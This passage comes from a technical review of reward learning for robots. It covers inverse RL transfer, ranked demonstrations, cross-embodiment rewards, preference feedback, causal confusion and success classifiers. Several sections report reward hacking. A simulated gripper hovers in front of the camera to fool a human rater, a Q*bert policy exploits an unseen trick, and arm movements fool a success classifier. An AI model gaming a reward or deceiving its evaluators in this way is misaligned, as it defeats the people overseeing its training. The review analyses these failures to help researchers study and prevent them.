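With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn its body and crawl forwards on its hind legs. No demonstration had shown this, so the reward must have captured something about moving forwards and not just the healthy ant's gait. The older method, GAN-GCL, which judges whole attempts instead of single steps, also had a state-only reward but learned badly even on the unchanged robot. Restricting the reward to states therefore helps only if the algorithm can learn the task.

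AIRL's score was 41% of the 315.5 achieved with the true reward, but that comparison depends on the training algorithm. With a newer algorithm, Arnob's damaged ants averaged 1,089 on the true reward over ten runs. If his setup was the same, the damaged body could score far more than 315.5, and the AIRL ant was further from the best possible gait than the table suggests.

### The price of ignoring actions

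Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL without changing the environment, using 50 demonstrations per task:

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward can depend on actions | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |

The state-only restriction made little difference to the swimmer's score and lowered the ant's by 12%, but it halved the half-cheetah's. A designer who doesn't expect the robot or its surroundings to change would therefore do better without the restriction.

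The loss on the half-cheetah may not be inherent in state-only rewards. Arnob compared four versions of AIRL on the ant, with one run of each, and got the best imitation from a version with a state-only reward. On the half-cheetah, that version did about as well as a strong imitation method that learns no separate reward.

### Experts trained on the answer

In all of these tests, the demonstrations came from a policy that the researchers had trained on the true reward. They hid that reward from the learning algorithm, then used it to score the results. This let them measure exactly how much reward the new policy lost, which is rarely possible with a human demonstrator.

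Simulation also makes the problem easier. The rewards were simple, such as reaching a point or running forwards, and depended mostly or entirely on the state, which suits a state-only method. The expert was consistent and close to optimal, as the theory assumes. The learner received exact positions and speeds, not camera images. The only changes were a moved wall and two weakened legs, so the tests didn't cover slippery objects, heavier loads or worn grippers.

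The expert also inherits any mistake in the reward that trained it, which matters more for specification failures. If the designer's reward had favoured flailing over running, as HumanoidBench's did, the expert would have flailed, and a perfect version of AIRL would have recovered a reward for flailing. These experiments test whether an algorithm can recover a reward that someone has already written. They don't test whether demonstrations express a person's intentions better than a written reward does, which would require demonstrations from people.

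### Bad reward or bad retraining?

Arnob used the same maze and damaged ant to test his own version of AIRL, which replaces the training algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is off-policy, meaning it learns from old recordings as well as new ones. Off-policy methods usually need much less practice than on-policy methods, which learn only from what the current policy has just done.

SAC solved the changed maze, but its scores varied widely between runs. Starting each episode from a random point along an expert's route improved the results and reduced the variation, as did building the policy from eight smaller networks. Every version failed on the damaged ant.

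Arnob suggests that the leg lengths in the original experiment may have made it easier for Fu and colleagues' ant to relearn walking. But in his own runs, SAC did well on the same damaged ant when it had the true reward, so the problem was more likely the learned reward or the retraining than the ant's body. Arnob also started retraining from the healthy ant's policy instead of a new one, and notes that such a policy explores little.

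Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment that can separate these causes. They learned AIRL rewards with either SAC or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, then retrained policies on each reward with each algorithm, which gave four combinations. The tests included the original maze and ant, two transfers to a more complicated maze, and an ant with legs twice as long.

Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whether SAC or PPO was used for retraining, so the rewards themselves were probably bad. Rewards learned with PPO were good enough for PPO to solve the simplest maze, but PPO couldn't make full use of them in the other tests. Only learning the reward with PPO and then retraining with SAC worked in all five tests, and the results came close to those of SAC trained on the true reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many reports of poor transfer, including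 Arnob's, came from the choice of algorithm and not from AIRL itself.

The combination also worked with rewards saved at six different points late in training and with demonstration sets of very different sizes. The ant's reward was still changing after 4 million training steps and needed about 9 million. A lab that stopped training early could easily mistake an unfinished reward for a failure of the method.

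The reason SAC learns worse rewards is less clear. Zhang and colleagues first blamed its built-in bonus for random choices, which they argue ends up in the learned reward and ties it to the original environment. AIRL's reward already includes such a bonus, the term −log π, so using SAC counts it twice. But Arnob dropped that term and his ant still failed, so double counting is probably not the whole explanation.

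In a later paper, Zhang and colleagues instead blame the reuse of old recordings. They argue that the algorithm must correct for the difference between the old and new policies, and that these corrections make learning unstable. But standard SAC doesn't make these corrections, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it. The two papers share some authors and describe the same five tests, each with five runs, so they are one piece of evidence for the PPO and SAC combination.

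A bad reward and failed retraining look the same from outside because the robot fails at the task either way. In simulation, the researchers can check whether the task is learnable by retraining on the true reward, but a designer who is learning a reward because nobody could write one has no true reward to use for this check.

### Averaging a hundred discriminators

Luo and colleagues' own method, DARL, is a different attempt to fix GAIL's discriminator. It lets the reward depend on actions but is meant to remove information about the environment's dynamics. Two networks encode the state and the action, and the discriminator receives only these codes. Another network learns to predict the next state from the codes. The encoding networks learn to make that prediction fail while keeping enough information to distinguish the expert from the policy.

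To deal with forgetting, DARL saves the discriminator every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the saved copies, about 100 by the end. The early copies can still detect the mistakes a policy makes early in training, and the later ones can distinguish finer differences.

The team tested this on four simulated bodies by changing gravity. For every episode they picked one of 20 values, ranging from about half to almost twice the Earth's gravity. They then checked how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether each training update had improved the policy:

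| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, reward can depend on actions | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A reward unrelated to the true one would agree with it about half the time. By this measure, AIRL's rewards were barely informative, and some were misleading. Policies learned about as well with DARL's reward as with the true one, while the other adversarial methods failed to produce a working policy.

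The numbers partly reflect whether each policy improved during training, because Luo and colleagues calculated agreement for each reward along the training run of its own policy. If a policy stops improving, its remaining changes are mostly noise and the two rewards will agree only by chance. Still, the gap is large, and the choice of algorithm can't easily explain it, because all the methods used PPO and DARL succeeded with it.

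Both parts of DARL seem to matter. On the half-cheetah, a version that didn't hide the dynamics learned to run under normal gravity but learned nothing when gravity changed. Saving more discriminators generally helped. But the method is sensitive to how strongly it removes information about the dynamics, because removing too little leaves the reward tied to the old environment and removing too much also discards information the reward depends on. Choosing the right setting requires knowing how well the trained policies perform, which again requires a reliable task metric.

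DARL also has no guarantee for larger changes. Its reward can depend on actions, so the transfer theorems imply that some change of dynamics would make that reward fail. Changing gravity is much milder than swapping two doors, because each motor still moves the same joint in the same direction.

### Copying the policy is a different test

Some papers on robust rewards never retrain a policy on the learned reward. *oIRL* (2020) describes a version of AIRL that divides a task among two or four smaller policies, called options, each with its own reward. A higher-level policy chooses among them. The idea is that a policy for one piece of a task, such as getting round a corner, may carry over to a new environment better than a single policy for the whole task.

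The researchers trained a policy in one environment and copied it unchanged into another. On an ant with one shortened leg, ordinary AIRL scored 134.3, the version with four options scored 167.1, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 335.4. The version with two options scored 122.6, lower than ordinary AIRL. The benefit of options was clearer in tasks with several stages. When an ant with doubled legs had to push a block out of its way, ordinary AIRL scored 0.02, the version with four options scored 0.55, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 0.90.

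These results show that the divided policy copes better with a changed body, but not that its rewards are more robust, because no policy learned from those rewards after the change. Copying a policy can give very different results from retraining on its reward. A copied AIRL policy scored −11.6 on an ant with doubled legs that had to walk sideways, where training on the true reward gave 142.9. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which also doubled an ant's legs, a policy retrained on the AIRL reward came close to the result from the true reward. The two tasks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but a learned reward can be useful even when the policy learned with it fails after being copied.

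### Combining dynamics and goals

Each AIRL transfer test above started from demonstrations in a single environment, but more recent work uses several. Villin and colleagues varied the mazes to identify the demonstrator's reward, while Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, tried to combine separate pieces of information from different demonstrations.

Suppose one expert runs slowly on ice and another runs fast on carpet, and the robot now has to run fast on ice. It has seen both the surface and the speed, but never together. A single reward learned from all the demonstrations may depend on the particular pairs it has seen. ConTraIRL therefore trains two coding networks. One learns what demonstrations with the same dynamics have in common, whatever the goal, and the other learns what demonstrations with the same goal have in common, whatever the dynamics. The reward for the new combination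 is the sum of two similarities:

reward = similarity to experts with these dynamics + similarity to experts with this goal

The program calculates each similarity by comparing the code for the robot's current state with the average code for expert states at the same stage of the task, such as standing, walking or running.

Gui and colleagues compared ConTraIRL with other methods for learning transferable rewards and for imitation, using four standard simulated bodies and simulated assistive robot tasks. ConTraIRL had the highest return on all four bodies and improved return and success rate on the assistive tasks.

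The method needs more information than AIRL does. The environment has to provide labels for the dynamics, the goal and the current stage of the task. The robot also receives a few expert states from the new combination, so it isn't completely unseen. To label the stages, someone has to decide what counts as progress, which is much of the work in writing a dense reward by hand. A mistake in those labels could cause the same kinds of failure.

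The proof that the reward transfers also assumes that some policy can match both groups of experts in the new environment. That seems reasonable for running on ice, but less so for a badly damaged robot. Fu and colleagues' ant succeeded by turning its body and crawling, which the healthy ant never did. A reward based on similarity to earlier experts could discourage such a solution, unless the few expert states from the new environment showed it.

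## Experiments that change the demonstrator or the feedback

### What the robot assumes about people

To infer a goal from someone's behaviour, a robot must assume something about how the two are connected. A person who steers a robot arm in a wide curve around a laptop may want to protect the laptop, or may just be bad at steering. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three assumptions that most algorithms use. The first is that the demonstrator always takes the best action. The second is the maximum-entropy model, which includes a bonus for random choices and underlies most of the proofs about demonstrations. The third, Boltzmann rationality, is similar but leaves out that bonus, and a number β represents how careful the demonstrator is.

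None of these three models describes people exactly. For example, all three usually discount the future by the same factor at every step. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite a large body of research suggesting that people instead discount hyperbolically, so that a delay matters more when it is close than when it is far away. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong assumptions about the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better assumptions reduced them.

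In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same two researchers worked out which errors matter. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the rewards rank all policies in the same order) to 1 (the rewards rank them in the opposite order). Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

A wrong value of β is harmless by this measure. If the algorithm uses β = 2 when the true value is 1, it infers rewards half as large as the real ones, and halving every reward doesn't change how the policies rank.

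If the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor, the learned reward can end up at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, however small the error. Skalse and Abate explain this with a world of three states, in which the robot can go from the start to the goal directly or by way of a stop. Suppose the demonstrator earns 1 point for going directly and nothing for the detour, and discounts by 0.9, but the algorithm assumes 0.91. One reward that fits the demonstrations gives 1 point for the direct route, 182 points for entering the stop and −200 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.91, the detour is worth 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0, as it should be. But if someone trains a policy on this reward with the demonstrator's real discount factor, the detour is worth 182 − 0.9 × 200 = 2, so the robot takes it instead of the direct route, which is worth only 1.

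Wrong assumptions about the dynamics can do the same. On a slippery floor, for example, the command to go right might move the robot right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Demonstrations on the slippery floor can't distinguish the two rewards, but on a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, the first gives 1 for going right and the second gives −1.

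These are worst cases. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would probably not choose one that gives 182 and −200 points for a stop that doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate say that excluding such rewards in advance might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward isn't excluded too. In the example, a policy trained with the same wrong discount factor of 0.91 would still go straight to the goal. So the theorems matter less for copying a behaviour in the same setting than for finding out what the demonstrator wanted. They also don't show how large the errors are in practice, and measuring that takes experiments with demonstrators who break the assumptions.

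### Doing better than the demonstrator

The most obvious way to make reward learning fail is to give the robot bad demonstrations. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats demonstrations as nearly optimal, so a robot with a slow and clumsy demonstrator learns to be slow and clumsy too.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. If a fall ranks below a slow walk and a slow walk ranks below a faster one, the network may learn to reward speed, so a run faster than any demonstration would earn a higher reward than all of them. T-REX gets enough training data from a few demonstrations by comparing thousands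 of short pieces cut from them.

The demonstrations for three simulated robots came from a policy that was still learning to run. In the hardest test, T-REX learned from only the worst nine attempts by the half-cheetah and by the hopper, and the worst 12 by the ant. With the learned reward plus a standard penalty for motor effort, the half-cheetah and the hopper ran further than the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality. The ant did worse than its demonstrator in one of two tests.

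T-REX also learned eight Atari games from 12 recordings each. The researchers blanked out the score and the number of lives on the screen, since the network could otherwise have based its reward on those. These are the 2019 results, with T-REX's best average over three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
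| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but a high score doesn't always mean the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the learned reward was poor at predicting the scores of new games. The policy scored 32,346 points by repeatedly making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Another possible cause is that they mapped every reward to between 0 and 1 before training the policy, so each extra step of play added to the total reward.

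T-REX can learn from imperfect rankings. On the hopper, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk ranked the Atari recordings, between 63% and 88% of their pairwise rankings agreed with the true scores, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked on most of the robot tests without human rankings, by assuming that the demonstrator's later attempts were better than its earlier ones.

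Most of these demonstrators were half-trained programs, though, which suit the method well because their attempts range from terrible to mediocre and differ mostly in the behavior that matters for the task. People's mistakes may be less helpful. If everyone who demonstrates a task passes too close to the laptop, a robot can't learn from any ranking of their attempts that it should keep away. Brown and colleagues did test T-REX on recordings of human beginners playing five Atari games, ranked by true score, and it clearly beat the best human recording in three of them.

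### Demonstrators with a different body

Even a perfect demonstration can be hard to use if the demonstrator has a different body from the robot. A person asked to put five pens in a cup would probably scoop them all up at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one by one. The motions have little in common, but both go through similar stages and end with the pens in the cup.

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns a reward from what videos of different demonstrators performing the same task have in common. A network turns each video frame into a code of 32 numbers. Training takes a frame from one video, finds the frames in another video with the most similar codes, and then looks for the best match back in the first video. If that match is not the original frame, training adjusts the network. To pass this test consistently, the network has to give similar codes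 to similar stages of the task, whoever is performing it. Training needs no labels for the frames or the demonstrators' bodies.

The reward is then

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ(s) is the code of the current image, g is the average code of the final frames of all the videos, and κ is a scaling constant. The robot earns more as the scene comes to look more like a finished task. This is a state-only reward, which is the kind that the transfer theorems favour, although those theorems assume a learner that sees the full state and not just a picture of it.

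The main test was a flat, simulated sweeping task with three pieces of debris and four bodies: a short, a medium and a long stick, and a round gripper with two arms. The long stick could sweep up all the debris at once, while the gripper took more than twice as long on average. For each body in turn, Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by each of the other three, then used it to train a policy for the unseen body. That body learned considerably faster than with the other learned rewards they tried, including a classifier trained to recognise finished states. In some cases it learned faster than with the true reward, which came only at the end of an episode.

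In another experiment, they learned the reward from videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated arm. The arm needed less practice than with an earlier method that required people to match frames from human and robot videos by hand. They didn't train a policy on a real robot.

XIRL rewards visible progress, so when a simulated arm bumped into a drawer instead of opening it, the arm still got partial credit for moving in the right direction. Zakka and colleagues count this as an advantage over the sparse reward, but a policy could also get stuck collecting partial credit beside a closed drawer, like the arm that grips the cube and never lifts it.

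XIRL also assumes that every demonstration succeeds. If some videos end in failure, their last frames distort g. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) drops this assumption and uses human feedback to help learn the codes. It combines the problem of a different body with the problem that T-REX addresses.

### Choosing between clips

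People can often judge a behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of a policy's behaviour while it was still training. A network learned a reward from these choices, the policy trained on that reward, and people then compared clips of its new behaviour. With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Atari games needed far more comparisons. Brown and colleagues cite the need for thousands of labels and constant supervision as a reason to start from ranked demonstrations instead. Researchers have since used comparisons to train large reward models meant to work across many tasks.

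In the best-known failure from this work, which is also in DeepMind's collection of specification gaming examples, a simulated gripper was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object, where it looked to the rater as if it was holding the object. Because the rater approved, the policy learned to hover there.

The learning algorithm worked as designed in this case. The rater answered honestly, the network learned to predict the answer, and the policy maximised the prediction. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the wrong reward, and testing on new comparisons wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the raters would have made the same mistake there. The remedy was to add lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. The error came from the camera view, whereas the one that let DeepMind's arm earn a grasping reward by flipping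 a Lego brick was in the code of a hand-written reward.

### Causal confusion

Even if the rater sees everything and judges correctly, the network can learn the wrong reason for their choices. Suppose a person always prefers the clip in which the robot picks up the larger box, and in every clip the larger box is red. A network that rewards picking up red things then predicts every choice. The mistake shows up only when the robot has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one. Researchers call this causal confusion, which means the learned reward depends on a feature that accompanied the preferred behavior but didn't cause the preference.

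In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2022), learned rewards made very few errors on new comparisons in several simulated tasks, yet policies trained on them did badly by the true reward. The problem was worse when the reward network's input included irrelevant features or lacked relevant information, and when the stated preferences contained mistakes. Training the policy also made the reward errors matter more, because it drove the robot into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

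In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested the box example in simulation. An arm had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. They swapped the colours for the test. A network trained only on camera images of the pulling task ranked every pair correctly with the original colours, but got only 5% right after the swap. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network had learned almost nothing except colour.

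### Asking people why

The remedy that Hwang and colleagues propose, called ReCouPLe, is to collect a short reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ, which can be pictured as a direction in space, and turns the description of the task into another list θ. A trainable network turns each clip into a list φ. The reward for the clip is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

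φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder

Training requires the part along the reason to explain the person's choice. The strict version of the method also pushes the remainder to contribute the same reward for both clips, so that anything in it, ideally including colour, can't affect the comparison. A looser version only requires the stated reason to matter more than the rest.

This table gives the share of pairs that each method ranked correctly after the colour swap, when learning from camera images:

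| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Four tasks together, no reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Four tasks together, reasons as an extra training signal | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Combining tasks with opposite colours produced much of the improvement, even when no reasons were given. This makes sense because if every large cube were red, the network could associate the phrase "the cube is larger" with redness and still satisfy ReCouPLe's training rules. A reason helps most when it recurs in situations where the accidental feature, here colour, is different.

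The benefit was smaller when the networks received exact positions instead of images. With four tasks, the strict version averaged 88% after the swap, compared with 86% for the same network without reasons. The gap was wider with two tasks. Accuracy on picking was 82%, compared with 54% for a network trained on that task alone. This 1.5-fold increase matches the largest accuracy improvement claimed in the paper's abstract.

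Not every comparison needs a reason. Accuracy on the picking task was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had one. With 16 ways of phrasing the reason, accuracy on this task rose from 82% to 87%.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the reward on a task that wasn't in the training data, picking up and placing an object without a wall in the way. ReCouPLe ranked 66% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55% without reasons. Policies trained on its rewards did up to twice as well as the alternatives, but the reward is still unreliable because it ranks a third of the pairs incorrectly.

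These experiments had no human participants. A program generated the preferences, and in the cube tasks it always gave the correct reason. A person might just say "that one looked better", or give a reason that didn't determine their preference. They might also have two reasons and mention only one, and the strict version would then train the network to ignore the other. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect, and that they haven't tried the method on a real robot.

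### Robots that ask about what was missing

Demonstrations can also leave a feature out. Someone who carries a cup of coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the difference by giving the demonstrator a separate level of care for each feature:

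P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Here τ is a demonstration, φ₁ might be its distance from the laptop, θ₁ is how much the person wants that distance, and β₁ is how much attention they paid to it. If β₁ is zero, the term vanishes, and the demonstrations carry no information about θ₁.

The ASQ method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. What counts as a lot depends on the feature, so ASQ compares the variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either cared about the feature or ignored it. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for that feature and the old ones for the rest.

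A simulated robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. It started with ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, and could ask for up to five more. ASQ generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. The advantage was small for some pairs of features. It also had little to recover for height above the table, because demonstrations that got the other three features right often got the height right too. When Merker and colleagues added four irrelevant objects, such as a fork, they had GPT-5.2 remove the features that a typical person wouldn't care about. This worked here, but it means the robot would never ask about an unusual preference.

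Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm by hand. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: after a plain request, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. The score was the change in true reward from using the learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories, as a fraction of the range between the worst and the best.

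With the explanation, the score rose by 0.021. It fell by 0.018 after a plain request and by 0.016 after watching the robot, and both differences from the explanation condition were significant (p < 0.001). But only the explanation condition used ASQ's special weighting of old and new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the score also fell by 0.017 in the explanation condition. So most of the gain came from telling the algorithm which feature to learn from the new demonstrations, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better. This is still a reason to ask, since people may not have focused on a feature if nobody mentioned it.

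The explanations changed what people did. They mostly reported focusing on the feature the robot had named, whereas people who had only watched the robot often misjudged what it was getting wrong. But participants interpreted "distance to the laptop" differently. Some kept as far away as possible, and others moved closer to show a safe working distance. The explanations didn't significantly reduce the workload, and people didn't clearly prefer them: five chose the explanation, five watching the robot, and two the plain request.

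Twelve people are enough to detect a large, consistent effect when everyone tries every condition, but too few to settle a question like which condition people prefer. If five of 12 prefer a condition, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. The participants also had moderate experience with robots, and the researchers told them the four goals in advance and scored the rewards against those goals. The study therefore tests whether people can convey an assigned goal, but not whether the robot can learn what they themselves want.

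The tabletop makes the problem easier in other ways. Only four features mattered, the robot had a formula for each, and only the arm moved. The explanation always named the right feature, so the experiment didn't test whether ASQ can find the gap in real people's demonstrations. In a kitchen, the neglected feature might be missing from the robot's list, such as a wet floor, and the robot can't ask about that. The researchers also tested each reward only by using it to choose among recorded trajectories. They didn't train a policy on it, which might have found behaviour that scores well by mistake.

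## Physical robots trained with a reward learned for the task at hand

### Turning a success classifier into a reward

Training a policy on a physical robot is a tougher test of a learned reward than choosing among recordings. Rewards are also harder to compute on a real arm than in simulation, because object positions have to be inferred from sensor data rather than read from the simulator. To reward the arm for pushing a mug onto a coaster, someone has to fit the mug with a sensor, write a program that finds the mug in the camera image, or learn the reward from images.

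The simplest learned reward is a success classifier, trained on pictures of the finished task and pictures of failures. The reward at each step is the logarithm of its estimated probability of success:

r = log p(success | image)

The logarithm spreads out the small probabilities. An image with a success probability of 0.1% gets a reward of −6.9, one with 1% gets −4.6, one with 10% gets −2.3 and one with 100% gets 0. Going from 0.1% to 1% raises the reward as much as going from 10% to 100%, so the arm can get useful feedback long before it succeeds. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) notes that this reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, much like a shaping reward. But it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because the robot receives the score at every step and nothing is later subtracted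 to cancel it.

The smooth rise also depends on the classifier. A neural network's output can jump abruptly between failure and success, which makes the reward almost as sparse as a plain success test. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues added blends of two images to the classifier's training data. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. Blending improved results a lot on two of their three simulated tasks and slightly worsened them on the third.

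### How a policy fools the classifier

The classifier learns only from the pictures people collected, but training pushes the policy toward any image that scores well. In an example from Singh's (2019) blog post *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. It learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that the failure pictures didn't cover, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the robot hadn't done the task.

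A person could add pictures of this movement to the failure examples, but the policy might then learn another trick. Ruling out every trick in advance would require failure pictures from everywhere the robot could go.

### Using the policy's own behaviour as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced a method called VICE that gets its failure examples from the policy. Some of them had also developed AIRL, and VICE uses the same kind of contest:

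1. Start with an untrained classifier and an untrained policy.
2. Improve the policy on the classifier's current reward.
3. Add the states the policy visited to the failures, and retrain the classifier to separate them from the user's success examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

If the arm finds a movement that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, images of that movement become failure examples in the next round and their reward drops. The user doesn't have to provide any failure examples. VICE needs only examples of the result, rather than the demonstrations of the whole task that AIRL needs, so the robot can find its own way to reach that result.

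The obvious risk is that the policy eventually succeeds, and VICE then labels real successes as failures. This does less damage than one might expect, because the user's success pictures stay in the training data. If training draws equally from both groups, the best possible output of an ordinary classifier for a given kind of image is

p = (share among successes) / (share among successes + share among failures)

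Suppose every success picture shows the mug on the coaster, and so do 10% of the supposed failures. The best output for that image is 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91. Even if the policy always succeeded and every supposed failure showed the mug on the coaster, the output would fall only to 0.5. An image of the mug beside the coaster never appears among the successes, so its output stays near zero, and a real success still scores higher.

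VICE also uses AIRL's form for the discriminator, so the learned function f, which serves as the reward, can still differ between good and bad states after the discriminator's output settles at 0.5. At convergence, f equals the logarithm of the success probability, though real training may stop well short of convergence.

Both arguments assume that the classifier treats the user's picture of a mug on a coaster the same as the robot's picture of that scene. But a network trained on only a few success pictures can memorise them, perhaps by the lighting on the day, and score the robot's real successes as failures. This overfitting is why VICE needs so many examples, usually around 50,000 for tasks with camera images, according to Singh and colleagues.

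### Asking a person about the best-looking images

They cut this to 80 images by letting the robot ask questions. At fixed intervals, it shows a person the image with the highest success score since the last question and asks whether the task is done. High-scoring images matter because a policy exploits false positives, and only images with high scores can be false positives. Asking about the images the classifier was least sure of worked less well.

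In the combined method, VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing, because VICE already counts the image as a failure. A "yes" corrects that mistake by adding the image to the successes. The image also stays among the failures, but it counts for much less there. By the end of the mug task there were about 6,200 failures and at most 105 successes, so if training draws equally from both, a confirmed image is drawn about 60 times as a success for each time it is drawn as a failure.

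A Sawyer robot arm learned three tasks this way from a small colour image, without any measurements of its joints or the objects. The table shows success rates over ten attempts:

| | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book into shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Training time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions without VICE | 60% | 100% | 0% |
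| VICE without questions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A method that succeeds in ten out of ten trials could still have a true success rate of about 70%. The results in the middle rows are even less certain. Asking questions did better than VICE on the mug task and worse on the book task, and both methods' results varied widely when Singh and colleagues ran each method five times in simulation. The combined method's lead over the fixed classifier is more convincing because it appears in all three tasks and in simulation.

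The cloth task also directly compares a learned reward with a hand-written one, which measured only how close the gripper was to a target position. With the hand-written reward, the arm learned to move the gripper there in a straight line, which earned a high reward but didn't drape the cloth. The reward learned from pictures of a draped cloth avoided this failure. A more careful designer might have avoided it too, but would have needed some way to measure the cloth's shape.

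The book task shows another advantage of using several success pictures. The shelf had more than one empty slot, and the pictures showed books in different slots. The arm usually chose the nearest slot. With a single target picture, it would have gone to the same slot every time.

### Fixed classifiers in SERL

Fixed classifiers can work, despite the 0% in the bottom row. How easily a policy can fool one depends on the failures in the classifier's training data. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) got excellent results from fixed classifiers in *SERL*, an open-source software package for training robot arms directly in the real world. The package lets the user choose a hand-written reward, a fixed classifier or VICE.

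In the main trials, a Franka arm learned three tasks with 20 demonstrations each:

| Task | Source of the reward | Training time | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a connector into a circuit board | Measured position of the gripper | 20 minutes | 100 of 100 |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | Fixed classifier | 31 minutes | 100 of 100 |
| Moving an object between two bins | Fixed classifiers | 105 minutes | 100 of 100 |

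The third task took longer because the arm learned two policies, one to move the object and one to put it back for the next attempt. A hundred successes in a row imply a true success rate of at least about 96% under the same conditions. Luo and colleagues also trained policies to copy 100 demonstrations directly, and these policies succeeded about a tenth as often on the circuit board and a fifth as often on the cable. So the arm must have learned a lot from the reward, not just from the demonstrations.

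None of these trials used VICE, so they don't show whether it would have helped. The policy probably had fewer chances than in the earlier experiments to produce an image that fooled the fixed classifier, because demonstrations gave it examples of sensible behaviour from the start, the work area was small, and wrist cameras gave a close view of the object.

The hand-written reward for the circuit board assumes that the gripper holds the connector rigidly. If the connector slipped, the robot could receive the reward for moving the gripper to the right position without inserting the connector.

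### What a success rate leaves out

These trials show that the learned reward was good enough to train a working policy for one task, with one robot and one camera setup, but not how often the reward was wrong during training. A final policy can succeed every time even if the classifier gave high scores to many failures early on.

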